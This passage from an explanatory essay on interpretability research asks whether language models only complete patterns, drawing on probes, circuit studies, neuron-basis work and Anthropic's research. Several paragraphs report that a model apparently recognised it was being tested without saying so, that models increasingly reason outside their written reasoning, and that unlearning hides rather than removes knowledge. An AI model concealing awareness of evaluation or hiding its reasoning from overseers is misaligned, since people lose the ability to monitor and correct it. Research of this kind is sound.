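| Tier | What the model would need | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | One feature for cups, however the text describes them | Check whether it responds to "mug", to the French "tasse" and to a photograph, but not to a football trophy also called a cup |
| State of the world | A state for where the marble is and what holds it up | Change "resting on the table" to "resting on the card", and see whether the answers about place and heat both change |
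| Principles | One mechanism for working out what moves along with what | Disable the mechanism that handles the card, and see whether questions about trays and glue go wrong too |

The test in the middle row is the most informative about a single answer, and the closest to what a functionalist would look for. If the intervention changed where the model said the marble was but not whether it said the marble would get hot, the model would have separate answers to two questions and no connected picture of the situation. The last test could also have a mixed result, since a model might use one mechanism for cards and trays, which hold the marble up from below, and another for glue. It would still be using a principle, though a narrower one than ours.

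### Good mechanisms beside shallow ones

A model that has a mechanism for a task doesn't always rely on it. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that language models contain a "motley mix" of mechanisms, from memorised passages and crude associations to general rules, which work side by side with little central control. For instance, when Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway responds to "plays" and "sport" by making sports in general more probable, while another responds to the name by making basketball more probable.

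Here the two pathways cooperate, but mechanisms can also conflict. In one experiment, researchers found a circuit (a group of components that carries out a particular computation) for judging whether a conclusion follows from its premises, whatever the premises are about. Other parts of the model could override it. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than a valid argument that all apples are fruits. People make similar mistakes. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which people were more likely to accept an invalid argument if they believed its conclusion.

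This makes single answers to the marble puzzle harder to interpret. Suppose a model has both a state that tracks the marble and an association between upturned cups and "on the table". In the original puzzle, both favour the right answer, so we can't tell which produced it. When someone slides a card under the cup, the state and the association favour different answers. If the model then says "on the table", it may have tracked the marble correctly but answered from the association instead. The same may happen with the altered riddles, on which models often gave the answer to the famous version, but only examining the models could confirm it.

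Beckmann and Queloz think the mixture of principles and shortcuts gives us less reason to trust a model than to trust a person who understands the subject. People use shortcuts too, but at their best they notice when a shortcut conflicts with a principle and override it, and they look for a few principles that explain many cases. We can't tell from a model's success, even across many cases, whether it relied on a principle or on many shortcuts that happened to agree.

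### Probes that failed to find truth

If a model had beliefs, we might expect it to have an internal state that distinguishes statements it takes to be true from those it takes to be false. Several groups have trained probes to find one. In 2024, Levinstein and Herrmann trained such probes on a set of statements and then tested them on their negations. According to Millière and Buckner, the probes did worse than chance.

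A probe that had learned nothing would be right about half the time, so one that does worse must have learned something misleading. For example, a probe that responded to the words "marble" and "table" but ignored "not" would give "The marble is on the table" and "The marble is not on the table" the same label. Whenever it was right about a statement, it would be wrong about its negation. Millière and Buckner suggest that the probes had learned to detect a feature that often accompanies truth, such as being a simple positive sentence of the kind that appears on Wikipedia.

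This is a serious problem for claims that a probe has read a model's beliefs, but it is weaker evidence that the model has none. The Othello network also seemed to have no simple record of its board until Nanda and colleagues probed for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. They could check their probes against the exact board, but nobody has a complete list of what a language model takes to be true, so a better truth probe would be much harder to recognise.

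### From small networks to deployed models

The clearest findings come from tiny networks that do one thing. An Othello board has 64 squares with three possible states each, and the game's rules never change. A network's success in tracking the board doesn't show that a chatbot can track an argument, a household or an economy. Beckmann and Queloz compare the Othello network to a fruit fly and warn against concluding too much from it.

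Larger models are also much harder to examine. In 2025, Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reported that people needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words. A reasoning model may write thousands of words before it answers. Even small models are hard to understand from their weights. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that a network can contain strong connections between features that never occur together in practice. Someone reading the weights like a computer program would mistake these connections for part of how the model works. Turner and colleagues had to study them in a single-layer model.

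In 2026 researchers got further with large models, mainly by translating internal activity into something people can read. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One copy receives a vector from inside the original model and describes it in English. The other tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. It fails if the description leaves out too much, so training favours informative descriptions.

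Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In some cases the descriptions suggested that Claude thought it was being tested, although it hadn't said so in its output. This bears directly on the dispute, since a system that merely strung words together would have no unstated view of its situation. But being able to rebuild a vector well from its description shows only that the vector carries the information, and the training doesn't specifically reward faithful descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their cases with other methods, such as varying the prompt.

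Anthropic also reports an internal "workspace" in Claude that holds thoughts which don't appear in its output. The work introduced the Jacobian lens, a tool that reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) described an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Applied to the marble puzzle, a tool like this might show a concept such as "left behind" before the model began its answer. Researchers would still have to intervene on that concept to learn whether the answer depended on it.

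### The argument about single neurons

Other researchers have gone back to studying individual neurons. The field had largely given this up because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. A famous neuron in an image-recognition network, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that tracing a model's circuits takes about as few neurons as sparse-autoencoder features. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* went further, arguing that most neurons are understandable even in very large models and that the field had misread its best-known evidence to the contrary.

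In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes a neuron respond and what it adds to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to texts about the Gospels and to texts about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. In both cases it makes "John" more probable, which explains a mixture that would otherwise look arbitrary. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts were spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for related concepts.

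Either side of the dispute could cite the "John" neuron, which shows that a mechanism can be easy to interpret but shallow. The neuron has one clear function, but that function concerns a word. It connects a disciple with a piece of software that shares only his name, which is the sort of regularity sceptics have in mind.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap examined models that had undergone "unlearning", further training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A model can therefore fail every question on a subject and still contain the relevant facts, which directly supports the distinction between performance and competence.

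Researchers still dispute how far the optimism about neurons extends. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that neurons can be described concisely and that researchers can predict when they will respond. They also found that a model could do nearly as well with only its most active neurons. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) notes that this last result came from one model, in which keeping about 8% of the neurons in the parts under test raised the prediction error by 2.9%. inneratom-ai then applied the same limit on added error to 23 models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has so many more neurons that it needed about twenty times as many. Explaining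 a single token in the largest model would therefore mean covering far more neurons, even if each one were easy to understand.

The two largest teams in the field have become less ambitious. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team had long aimed to understand a model's mechanisms fully, but this has proved difficult, and it now concentrates on work that can improve safety within about 18 months. It made the change partly because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so its written reasoning is a less complete record of how it reaches an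 answer.

Researchers can know some things about a model without fully understanding it, just as doctors know that damage to one area of the brain impairs speech without fully understanding the brain. But without a complete account of the model, researchers who find a good mechanism can't rule out that a shallow one produced most of the behaviour. If they find nothing, the good mechanism may still be elsewhere in the model.

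### What remains of pattern-completion

The claim that a model merely completes patterns can mean that it retrieves stored text, counts short word sequences, interpolates between familiar cases, or does nothing beyond its training objective. Evidence from inside models bears differently on each reading.

Models retrieve some replies from memory, and researchers can now partly separate this retrieval from other abilities. Beckmann and Queloz describe a 2025 study in which Merullo and colleagues ranked a model's weights by how much small changes to them would raise its average prediction error. Weights that matter only for a few texts hardly affect this average. When the researchers removed components made up of such weights, the model became much worse at reciting passages and answering factual questions from memory, but largely kept its ability to reason logically and answer questions about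 a text it was given. If the model had retrieved all its replies from memory, these abilities should have declined together.

The counting reading fits the evidence worst. Even very simple networks learn a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word in the text and makes whatever followed it more probable. This is pattern-completion in the most literal sense, but it works even on random strings that nobody has written before, so it has no counts to rely on. The Othello network is even further from a table of counts, because the colour of a disc can depend on moves from much earlier in the game.

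The claim that models only interpolate is harder to refute, because it depends on what kind of similarity a model uses. Behavioural tests provide only indirect evidence of this, but interpretability research can sometimes identify it. The network for modular addition treats 55 + 71 and 60 + 66 as alike because both rotations end at the same point, and it would be odd to call that resemblance superficial. The claim that models rely only on surface similarity is therefore false for these small networks. For deployed models, it is false of some mechanisms, such as those for adding 36 and 59, and apparently true of others.

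The Othello network only predicts the next move, but it does so by keeping track of the board. So although "it only predicts the next token" correctly describes a language model's output, it doesn't follow that nothing more interesting happens inside.

That leaves the sceptic with a narrower claim, that shallow mechanisms produced a particular reply or kind of reply. This is often plausible, but nobody has checked it for most replies from deployed models. In the case of the marble, a sceptic could now say in advance that it would count against the claim if researchers found an internal state that represents what is holding the marble up, changes when the card goes under the cup, and changes the answer when someone alters it.
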